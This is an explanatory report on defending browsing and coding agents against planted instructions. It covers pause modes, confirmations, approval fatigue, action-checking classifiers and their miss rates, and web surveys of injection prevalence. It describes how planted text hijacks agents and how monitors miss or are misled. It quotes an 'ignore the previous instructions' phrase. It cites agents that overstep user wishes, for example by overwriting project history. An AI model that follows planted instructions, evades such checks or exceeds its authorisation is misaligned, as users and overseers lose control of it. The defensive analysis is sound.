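OpenAI also pauses its agents in situations where a mistake would be serious, whether or not anything looks like an attack. In watch mode, the agent stops when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, and the user can resume the run when they return. OpenAI introduced watch mode in Operator for sites such as email services. In ChatGPT agent, it switched on when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run.

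Like a source filter, watch mode works no matter how an attacker words the planted text. It depends on a list of sensitive sites and on the user's attention. The software can check that the right tab is open, but the user can keep it open without reading it.

OpenAI has not published a recall figure for watch mode. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) describes an informal test on GitHub and a banking site in October 2025. Atlas kept working on both sites after Willison switched to another application. The browser tab may still have counted as active, or GitHub may not have been on OpenAI's list of sites where Atlas should pause. A missing list entry is a less likely explanation for the banking site, because OpenAI had named financial institutions as an example of such sites.

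OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, and pointed users to its desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent still lists watch mode, confirmations and injection monitoring among the safeguards.

### Confirmations before consequential actions

In a confirmation, the agent's own model pauses before an action such as sending an email or completing a purchase and prompts the user to approve it.

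OpenAI introduced confirmations mainly to catch the agent's own mistakes. Without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as sending an email to the wrong person. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

Recall here means how often the model asked for confirmation when an action needed it. OpenAI measured it for Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories, and later reports add separate figures for the most serious actions. The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

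| Model | General recall | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o, January 2025 | 92% | not given | not given |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | not given |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The general figure barely changed in fifteen months, although the tests may not be identical. OpenAI considers the 91% for ChatGPT agent an underestimate because of limitations in the test. The models are more reliable with money, which suggests that OpenAI trained hardest on the actions with the worst consequences. GPT-5.5 would still send about one high-stakes message in 50 without asking the user.

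OpenAI presents these results as a test of mistakes, not of attacks. In an attack, planted text may have hijacked the same model that decides whether to ask the user, and an attacker can try to convince that model that the user has already agreed. Recall under attack could therefore be well below 94%. The reports also omit how often the models ask unnecessarily. Without that figure, high recall doesn't show that a model is usable, since a model could achieve perfect recall by asking before every click.

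OpenAI puts the rules for confirmations in the model's instructions, both in ChatGPT and for developers, so it can change them quickly without retraining the model. Developers can also set their own rules.

### How people answer repeated prompts

Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Most of the evidence for it comes from coding agents, which traditionally ask before running commands or changing files.

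According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore showed 1,053 paid professional testers a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

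The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were low from the start.

Browser confirmations may work better, because most people can understand "Send this letter to your CEO?" more easily than a line of code. The wording of prompts seems to matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that prompts in some products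 ask whether to allow an action without giving any context.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people and found that 13 had chosen "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns developers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. A browser that learned from such clicks to ask less often would remove the safeguard for the users who already paid the least attention.

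### What a pause is worth

A pause protects the user only if the monitor triggers it and the user then stops the agent. The share of attacks stopped is therefore the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of pauses in which the user decides correctly. With Operator's recall of 99%, pauses stop about 89% of attacks if users decide correctly 90% of the time. They stop about 13% if users decide correctly 13.6% of the time, as in Anthropic's experiment, and about 5% at the 5% rate from late in a session. Once users approve by habit, improving the monitor makes almost no difference.

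Users should pay more attention to Operator's warnings than to coding agents' permission prompts. At the measured false-positive rate, a user would see about one needless warning for every six tasks of 50 screens, whereas coding agents can ask for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A warning also signals that something may be wrong, while a permission prompt looks the same for safe and dangerous commands. But if nearly all the warnings are false alarms, users may learn to dismiss them too.

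Users are more likely to approve confirmations out of habit because these appear during ordinary work. Someone whose agent sends 30 emails a day will approve 30 harmless messages before the first bad one. An attacker can make this worse by having the hijacked agent keep asking until the user gives in, as Franklin and colleagues warned.

Asking users fewer, larger questions may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people do read plans. But a plan cannot reveal an attack that the agent only encounters later, so something still has to check individual actions.

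Developers can also reduce the number of questions the agent asks the user by limiting what it can damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which closes off most of the computer, cut its permission prompts by 84%. Limiting damage is harder with a browsing agent, because it needs access to the same user accounts that the attacker wants.

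Anthropic now leaves most approval decisions in Claude Code to an automated check. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

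## Checking each action against the user's request

In an action check, a second model decides in place of the user whether to approve each proposed action, by comparing it with the user's request. Like other behaviour monitors, the check does not have to recognise the planted text, and it can also stop mistakes that no attacker caused.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for an acceptable action. The agent must be acting on the user's request and not on someone else's instructions. The action must have no unauthorised or unwanted consequences. It must also plausibly contribute to the task, directly or indirectly. An agent that opens the wrong kettle page and goes back wastes a step but still meets all three conditions.

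An action can be useful for the task and still not be permitted. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests recipes. Switching on the microphone might pick up talk about ingredients, but a request for recipes does not authorise the assistant to record the room. Because an agent can stay on task while taking an action it should not, the framework judges single actions separately from the run as a whole.

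### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google built the critic with Gemini, as a separate model from the one that reads pages and plans. Parker describes how the two work together:

1. The planning model reads the user's instructions and the page, then proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to the cart.
2. The critic receives metadata about the action, but no raw page content.
3. The critic judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and approves or vetoes it.
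4. Chrome carries out an approved action. After a veto, the critic sends feedback and the planning model revises its plan.
5. If the vetoes continue, the planning model can return control to the user.

The design borrows from the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model handles untrusted text and a second model, which never reads that text, controls what happens. If the critic read the same page as the planner, a passage that fooled one could well fool the other, especially since Google built both on Gemini. Because the critic never sees the page, an attacker can't address it and has to make the planner propose an action that looks right to the critic.

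Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic directly. An attacker may still be able to do so indirectly, through the text that a hijacked planner has the agent type or the labels that a website's owner puts on its buttons. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) raises this objection to the confirmations that browsers show to people, which describe the pending action in words from the model or the page. Parker does not list what the critic's metadata contains, so it is unclear how far the objection applies to Chrome.

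Withholding the page also leaves the critic with less information. If the user wants a blue T-shirt for under £20, the metadata might show that the agent is adding an item to a cart on a clothing site, but not the item's colour or price. Parker accepts that the critic has less context but argues that its job is simpler, since it only has to approve or reject each action. Google has published neither the critic's recall nor its false-positive rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how well it works with this limited context.

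### The two stages of auto mode

Anthropic has published much more about the check in auto mode, a feature of its coding agent, Claude Code. Fixed rules let the agent skip the check when it reads or searches files, or edits files inside the user's project, where version control makes changes easy to review. A classifier judges all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

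The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which contain the exact commands. Anthropic removes the results of those calls, because planted text arrives there. It also removes Claude's own explanations, since a hijacked or overeager agent might argue that the user had already given permission. The classifier then works in two stages:

1. It answers with a single token, block or allow, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. Allowed actions go ahead at once.
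2. If the first answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides. The agent is stopped only if this second answer is also to block.

Anthropic measured both stages, entirely on coding work:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
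| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Its 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Those 52 actions also came from an agent trying too hard to help, not from an attacker. The synthetic data thefts are closer to what a hijacked agent would do.

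In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, it could treat "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history, although the user had not agreed to that.

Anthropic later improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The main change was to give the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

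An outside test, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, was far less favourable. On deliberately ambiguous server-administration tasks, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Fixed rules let some actions bypass the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of the bad actions in the category that it does review. Ambiguous requests are the hardest case for this kind of check, because it has only the user's words to compare the action with. The gap between 17% and 81% is probably due more to how clearly the users expressed themselves than to any disagreement about the classifier.

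### The same check in a browser

Claude in Chrome uses auto mode's mechanism to review actions such as opening a new website or entering text. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the agent handles a blocked action much as it does in Claude Code, and users can turn the check off by choosing "Skip all approvals". Some actions, including purchases and permanent deletions, are forbidden in every mode.

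Unlike the coding version, the check in the browser can see the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. It probably needs the screenshot because a click is identified only by its position, which could be that of "Save draft" or "Send", whereas a command to delete a folder names the folder. But a screenshot can contain an attacker's text, so the browser version lacks the strict separation that protects the coding version.

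Ning and colleagues tested a check on a computer-use agent's actions with different records of the agent's earlier steps. The check did worst with a bare list of actions, better when screenshots accompanied the list, and best with a sentence or so describing each step and its result. These summaries also cut the time per check from 18 seconds to 11. Anthropic found the reverse in coding, where adding tool results and Claude's messages made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. One possible explanation is that a click, unlike a command, is hard to interpret without context.

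Planted text could still reach the check by influencing a summary, because the model that writes the summaries has to read the page.

Anthropic has not published separate miss or false-positive rates for the browser check. Its published browser results with the check on also reflect the effects of its content scanners and the model's own resistance. The 0.4% and 5.7% rates from coding are therefore weak evidence of how the check performs on web pages.

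### LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck

Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall combines PromptGuard 2, the small detector of planted text, with a scanner for insecure code and an action check called AlignmentCheck. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, this check gives a language model a few worked examples and asks it to compare the agent's whole run with the user's stated goal. The run includes the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic deliberately removes.

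Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial* gives a sample verdict on an agent that books an appointment and sends a confirmation email, as its user asked, and then tries to attach a malicious file. AlignmentCheck records its observations, finds the attachment unrelated to the booking, classifies the agent as compromised and calls for a human decision.

A checker that reads the agent's reasoning can detect a hijacking earlier. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a planted instruction on a travel site makes a holiday-planning agent start summarising the user's chat history for an attacker. AlignmentCheck is meant to stop the run at that point, before the agent sends anything. However, a hijacked agent may repeat the attacker's justification in its reasoning, which may mislead the checker. Anthropic removed the reasoning from its checker's input because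 of this risk. It sees the two approaches as complementary, because some attacks show up in the reasoning and others only in the action.

The checks described so far differ mainly in what they receive:

| Check | The agent's actions | The agent's reasoning | Page content |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | Metadata | Not stated | No raw content |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | Full commands | No | No |
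| Auto mode in Claude in Chrome | Yes | Not stated | Latest screenshot |
| AlignmentCheck | Whole run | Yes | Whatever the run's record includes |

*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 4 Maverick, detected 83% of attacks in a private Meta dataset, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Meta also tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, where attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with no defence. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports that the success rate fell to 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone and to 1.75% with PromptGuard 2 added.

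The combination also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by about a tenth, from 47.7% to 42.7%. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls the alignment check "still experimental", although Meta uses the wider system in production. AgentDojo's agents call tools by name, which gives a checker clearer evidence than clicks on a web page would.

### Error rates for clicks and typing

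The best published error rates for clicks and typing come from Ning and colleagues. They collected 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen, and people labelled 1,000 of them as misaligned. More than half of these followed planted instructions, and the rest were the agents' own errors, some of which the researchers had introduced on purpose.

Their check, DeAction, first approves actions that are obviously part of the task. It examines the rest more slowly. It looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the request. The table compares DeAction with two older methods. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

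| Check and underlying model | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 76.8% | 89.9% | about 7% |
| Task Shield, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 73.6% | 61.3% | about 37% |
| InferAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0% | 48.4% | about 81% |

It is easy to misjudge whether an action serves the user's request, because many legitimate steps, such as closing a pop-up or opening a settings menu, have no obvious connection to what the user typed. InferAct's recall is high, but a program that flagged every action in the same data would have had perfect recall and a precision of 44%.

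DeAction also worked on live agents, cutting the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 6% on a set of high-risk tasks with planted instructions. On ordinary desktop tasks, Claude's success rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, while that of OpenAI's computer-use agent rose from 26.0% to 30.7%, perhaps because the check corrected some of its mistakes. When DeAction flagged a step, its feedback led the agent to an acceptable action 78% of the time. Checking took about 7 seconds of the average 28-second step.

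All the attack rates are even percentages, which suggests about 50 test tasks, so one task would shift a rate by two points. DeAction also searches the screen for planted instructions, so some of its success comes from scanning rather than from comparing actions with the user's request.

### The resignation letter under an action check

In the resignation-letter example, the user wants an out-of-office reply, and the agent opens an unread email along the way. A check would probably allow this, since reading mail is a normal part of mailbox tasks. Opening the email exposes the planning model to the planted text.

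The agent then starts a letter of resignation to the CEO. The critic can easily veto this if its metadata includes the recipient and the text. The planner receives the feedback, but the planted instructions are still in its input, so it may propose the letter again. The critic can veto it each time, so the letter stays unsent even if the hijacked planner never returns control to the user.

The result is less certain if the metadata shows only that the agent is about to click a button in the user's webmail, since setting up an automatic reply also involves clicking buttons there. Auto mode's classifier should detect the hijacking more easily, because the tool call includes the text the agent types. AlignmentCheck might flag the hijacking before the agent types anything, if the agent's reasoning starts to discuss resigning.

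### When the planted step fits the task

Attackers can choose a goal that looks like part of the user's task. Meta gives the example of a travel site that tells an agent to send the user's passport scans to an outside address, supposedly to plan the holiday better. Travel bookings do sometimes require passport details. A check that covers the destination address can still catch this attack, because the address belongs to neither an airline nor a hotel.

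The check has less evidence of an attack if the destination is legitimate too. Suppose the planted review on the kettle shop's page steers the agent to a more expensive listing of the same kettle. The agent proposes to put a kettle in the basket, as the user asked, at a shop that Chrome has already approved for the task. A check that receives only the type of action and the site will almost certainly approve it.

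A page can also make a legitimate click do something the user didn't ask for. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) studies pages where an option is already selected or a setting already saved. To book a flight the user asked for, the agent has to press "Continue", but if the page has ticked a box for travel insurance, the same click also buys the insurance. The paper's system, Veer, checks the state of the page as well as the action. If the click would have an unauthorised result, Veer first changes the page, for instance by clearing the box, and then verifies the change.

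*The Verifiable Action Card* proposes a related design for confirmations that would also help an automated check. The browser reads the real destination, recipient, amount and file from the form the agent is about to submit, rather than relying on a button's label. It records whether each detail came from the user's request or from the page, and confirms the details again at the moment of action so that the page cannot swap them.

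A check that can see the amount could reject the expensive kettle if the user had set a price limit. Without a limit, it would have to compare the two listings, which means reading the page. Even checks that read the screen can be fooled. Ning and colleagues found that DeAction missed some well-disguised instructions.

### Attacks that only change the answer

An attacker may not need the agent to do anything unusual. If the user asks which of two shops sells a kettle for less, planted text can make the agent name the wrong one. The agent opens two relevant pages, reads them and replies, so every action matches the request. The harm comes when the user believes the answer and buys the kettle from the more expensive shop.

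In its test of adapted attacks, *BrowseSafe++* separates goals of this kind from goals that change something, such as a file or a message. An automated attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, and the table gives the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded. None of the tested agents had an action check.

| Agent | Attacks that only change the answer | Attacks that change something |
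|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Action checks are designed to stop attacks that change something, but the stronger agents already resisted these much better than answer-only attacks. The overall rates imply that about 70% of the tasks had answer-only goals. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 30.7% of all tasks, and answer-only attacks account for about 28 of those percentage points. A perfect action check that stopped every other attack would therefore have lowered the rate only to about 28%. For GPT-5.5, it would have lowered the rate from 65% to about 57%.

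Those proportions depend on the mix of goals in the test, and a wrong answer is often less serious than a stolen password. In the full benchmark, most of which comes from live websites, 43% of the planted instructions are meant to cause an unauthorised action and 18% to extract information. Only 3% are meant to misinform, but another 34% are meant to disrupt the task, which an attacker can sometimes do through the answer alone.

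A developer could extend the check to the agent's final answer. AlignmentCheck already examines the agent's output, and it might flag a reply about kettles that advertised a casino. It would probably miss a reply that named the wrong shop, because the user asked for that kind of reply. To find the error, the checker would have to read the prices itself, on the same pages where the attacker planted the text.

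## False alarms when real attacks are rare

Attacks made up half of the pages in the BrowseSafe++ test and about a quarter of the text in WAInjectBench, but they are much rarer among the pages a browsing agent visits in real use. A detector that does well on such a test can therefore still raise nearly all its alarms on harmless pages when deployed. The share of false alarms depends on how common planted instructions are on the live web.

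### What surveys of the web have found

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. They checked the matches, partly by hand and partly by labelling similar ones as a group, and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000 of the addresses searched.

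The true figure is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording, most languages other than English and any text inside images. Common Crawl also contains little from behind login walls and can miss instructions that a site shows only to AI agents. However, at least 5,408 of the 12,075 instructions on these pages were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of a page and browsers do not display. An agent that works from screenshots or page text would not normally receive them.

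Site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions. Comments by strangers, the closest match to the planted review on the kettle shop's page, contained only 220 instructions on 127 pages. Another 2,058 pages carried instructions in job adverts, marketplace listings and similar material that outsiders supplied.

To study the instructions' aims, Khodayari and colleagues added pages from two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 instructions. Some instructions have more than one aim, so the percentages for the different aims add up to more than 100%.

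| Aim | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text from reuse | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose visitors that are bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of these texts target scrapers, the programs that copy pages in bulk. A publisher who writes "Do not train on this content" is not trying to hijack a web-browsing agent. If "attack" means only instructions intended to turn an agent against its user, the survey found far fewer than 9,676 pages containing attacks.

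Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), which also searched Common Crawl, describes a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI away and harmless guidance for AI summaries. A few texts tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but most of their writers seemed to be experimenting. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google does not give the underlying counts.

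Security companies have since described more deliberate fraud. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, documents a scam page selling "military glasses", with hidden text that told an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found ten prompt injections with aims such as financial fraud, deleting data and stealing API keys. Several domains shared the same templates, which Forcepoint takes as a sign of organised tooling. But neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

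In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported two live campaigns that Zscaler had found. One ran a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both groups of attackers had pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. An agent that searches the web may therefore encounter attacks more often than if it visited pages at random.

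It is harder to establish whether any of these texts have done harm, because a scan of web pages finds attempts but can't determine whether they succeeded. In the case of the military glasses, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working advertising reviewer. Khodayari and colleagues replayed planted texts to test their effect on models. They had 13 models summarise 100 pages, each with a different planted text, in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading plain text, and was 0.6% for the closed commercial models. Writing a summary is a narrow test, and about an eighth of the runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

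Chen and colleagues replayed planted texts from BrowseSafe++ against seven complete agents, which had tools and private data that an attacker could misuse. With their original wording, the texts achieved the attacker's goal on 0.5 to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. So most of today's planted instructions fail, but an agent that reads enough pages could still follow some of them.

### A year of pages from one agent

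The BrowseSafe++ collection offers a view that a crawl cannot, since it starts from pages that people's agents really read. It covers a deployed browser agent from September 1, 2025 to September 21, 2026:

1. As the agent worked, a classifier based on a language model and a set of 25 text patterns picked out suspicious pages. The researchers kept every page the classifier flagged, about 603,000, plus a sample of up to 3,000 pattern matches a day. Together these made 1,152,315 candidates.
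2. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 pages.
3. The panel of three models then judged every page, and only 58,036 pages (5.3%) got the required four votes out of six.

These numbers imply that the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was at most roughly 9.6%. That figure assumes all 58,036 confirmed pages came from its 603,000 flags. Some of those pages presumably came from the pattern matches, which would lower the figure. If the confirmed pages were spread evenly over both groups, precision would be around 5%.

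Other uncertainties could raise the figure. The 603,000 flags include duplicates, but the confirmed pages do not. If all 59,358 discarded duplicates were attacks that the classifier had flagged, its precision would have been about 19%. The panel may also have rejected subtle attacks that the classifier was right to flag, but it would have to have missed a great many for most of the flags to be correct. Low precision does not mean that the classifier was badly made, because a first filter can tolerate many false alarms if its flags are then inspected more closely.

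The collection can't show how common attacks are, because it starts from suspicious pages rather than everything the agent read. It does suggest that agents encounter attacks in places a public crawl rarely reaches. In more than 12,000 of the 38,675 finished pairs, the planted text is in a shared document, an email or a message. About 18% of the planted instructions are meant to extract information, compared with 0.1% in the crawl. Part of that gap probably comes from the labels, which language models assigned, and from the attacks that Chen and colleagues carried over from the first BrowseSafe benchmark.

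### How rarity lowers precision

Precision follows from three numbers: recall (r), the false-positive rate (f) and prevalence (π), the share of pages that carry an attack. Suppose a detector inspects N pages. There are πN attacks among them, and it flags rπN of those. It also flags f(1 − π)N of the harmless pages. Precision is the share of all these flags that are attacks, and N cancels out:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

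Suppose one page in 10,000 carries an attack. A million pages then include 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless pages. The table shows the formula's results for three detectors, using their recall and false-positive rates from earlier tests.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall | Attacks flagged | Harmless pages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's injection monitor | 0.34% | 99% | 99 | 3,400 | 2.8% |
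| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 1.35% | 98% | 98 | 13,499 | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | 14.3% | 96.5% | 97 | 142,986 | 0.07% |

Most alarms are false in every row. Operator's monitor raises about 34 false alarms for each attack it catches, BrowseSafe-Guard about 138 and GPT-6 Astra nearly 1,500. With the same error rates, BrowseSafe-Guard has a precision of almost 99% on the BrowseSafe++ test, where half the pages are attacks.

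Better recall would hardly improve precision. If Operator's monitor caught all 100 attacks instead of 99, its precision would rise from 2.8% to 2.9%. For half of its alarms to be real, a detector must flag no more harmless pages than attacks, so its false-positive rate has to be about as low as the prevalence of attacks. Here that is 0.01%, about 1/34 of the monitor's current false-positive rate.

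In the Common Crawl survey, a plain phrase search wrongly matched only about nine harmless pages per million. As a result, 9,676 of the 20,350 pages it matched (48%) contained real attacks, even though attacks appeared on fewer than one page in 100,000. The share is this high partly because Khodayari and colleagues accepted every match in an HTTP header as real. Outside the headers, roughly 30% of the matching passages were planted instructions. Searching only for set phrases kept false alarms low, but it also missed an unknown number of attacks worded differently.

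Developers would struggle even to measure a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The BrowseSafe++ test has 9,175 clean pages, and a detector with that rate should raise about one false alarm or none on them. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%, developers would need to run the detector on around 30,000 clean pages without a false alarm.

The rates in the table may also differ in ordinary browsing. The clean pages in BrowseSafe++ are copies of pages that attracted an attack, so they may look more suspicious than the average page. Operator's rate comes from everyday screens, so it is the most realistic of the three.

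The prevalence of one in 10,000 is an assumption. At the one in 124,000 found in Common Crawl, the precision of Operator's monitor would fall to about 0.2%. The BrowseSafe++ collection suggests a higher prevalence. A classifier as accurate as Operator's monitor could reach the collection's 9.6% ceiling on precision only if about one page in 2,700 carried an attack. If the real precision was near that ceiling, either agents encounter many more attacks than a crawler does, or Perplexity's classifier has an unusually low false-positive rate.

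### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A recipe site might post a correction that begins "Ignore the previous instructions for the glaze". A detector that flags harmless text like this because it contains instruction-like language is showing over-defence. Li and colleagues (2025) built NotInject, a test that measures over-defence using harmless text with words common in attacks, and PIGuard, a detector designed to reduce it.

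A separate test is useful because an ordinary false-positive rate can hide the problem. If only one harmless page in 1,000 contains such words, a detector could flag every one of them and add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall rate, but the people who read those pages would notice. According to the benchmark comparison in *BrowseSafe++*, NotInject does not use web pages, so a good score on it does not show how a detector handles menus, forms and hidden labels.

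Some of the worst false alarms on the web come from pages about prompt injection. When Google searched for typical attack phrases, most of the matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted examples. Unit 42's report opens with a request that AI agents treat the page as educational and not follow the commands it quotes. The request is meant to protect readers' agents, but a detector that looks for text addressed to an AI would probably flag it.

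The surveys dealt with this by looking at context. Google used its Gemini model to classify suspicious text as part of the page's narrative or seemingly out of place, and people reviewed the results. In the other Common Crawl survey, reviewers checked whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine or was only quoted or explained.

Visibility is another clue. About 87% of the instructions in that survey were invisible to human visitors, while a security article displays its examples openly. However, invisible text alone is weak evidence because ordinary pages often contain it too, as the distractors in the first BrowseSafe benchmark showed. A scanner that receives only plain text cannot use this clue.

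### What filtering can cost a task

False-positive rates are calculated per page, but users care whether the agent finishes its task, and one wrongly deleted link can stop it. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured task completion under several defences. Their attack diverts an agent partway through a long task and then lets it finish, so the user is less likely to notice.

The test used an agent running DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, with 24 tasks on a simulated website and 20 in a simulated file system. Three of the defences warn the agent to ignore planted instructions. One gives the warning once at the start, one repeats it alongside everything the agent reads, and one combines it with a reminder of the user's task. The two filters split what the agent reads into segments, and a language model deletes the ones that look planted. One filter does this every time, and the other does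 it only if the content as a whole first looks attacked.

| Defence | Website: attacks that succeeded | Website: user tasks completed | Files: attacks that succeeded | Files: user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 75% | 25% | 40% |
| Instruction at the start | 29% | 58% | 20% | 65% |
| Instruction at every step | 13% | 58% | 0% | 25% |
| Reminder of the user's task | 13% | 50% | 5% | 25% |
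| Filter after a first check | 4% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter every time | 4% | 58% | 0% | 0% |

The filters stopped the most attacks. On the website, only one of 24 still succeeded. In the file system none did, but the agent also failed all 20 of its users' tasks, even with three attempts at each, because the filters had deleted the folder and file contents it needed to find its way.

Every run in the table included an attack, so the table doesn't show how the filters would affect task completion on clean pages. The attack itself lowered completion. With no attack and no defence, the agent completed 96% of the website tasks and 95% of the file tasks, compared with 75% and 40% in the first row. But completion of the file tasks fell from 40% to zero after the filters were added, with the same attack in place.

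The website results are less alarming. With the filters, the agent completed four to six fewer of the 24 tasks. When it had three attempts at each task, it completed 71 to 79% of them at least once, compared with 92% without a defence. Both filters also used the same general-purpose model that ran the agent, with no special training in spotting attacks. A trained detector such as BrowseSafe-Guard might delete much less. Liu and colleagues conclude that blocking their attack sacrifices the agent's usability, which is fair for the defences they tried, but none of those involved training.

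### Choosing a threshold and a response

Where to set a detector's threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let B be the cost of a needless block, M the cost of a missed attack, and p the probability that a page with a given score is an attack. Blocking the page is worthwhile if:

p × M > (1 − p) × B

Blocking on an alarm is worthwhile only if a missed attack does at least (1 − p)/p times as much harm as a needless block. This ratio is the number of false alarms for each real one. For a rough comparison, we can take p to be a detector's precision over all its alarms. If one page in 10,000 contains an attack, the ratio is about 34 for Operator's monitor, 138 for BrowseSafe-Guard and nearly 1,500 for GPT-6 Astra.

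Suppose a needless block wastes one minute of the user's time, perhaps because they have to look up a price by hand. Blocking on BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms is then worthwhile if a missed attack does more harm, on average, than losing 138 minutes. An attack that steals an email account easily exceeds that threshold, unlike one that only adds a silly sentence to a summary.

Most missed attacks fail anyway because the agent ignores them. If 2% of planted texts succeed, as in the replay against Claude Sonnet 5, a successful hijacking would have to cause a loss of about 115 hours before blocking was worth the interruptions. When an automated attacker kept revising the texts, it succeeded on 31% of tasks, and at that rate the break-even loss drops to about seven and a half hours. The right threshold therefore depends on how well the agent resists attacks and what kind of attacker the developer expects.

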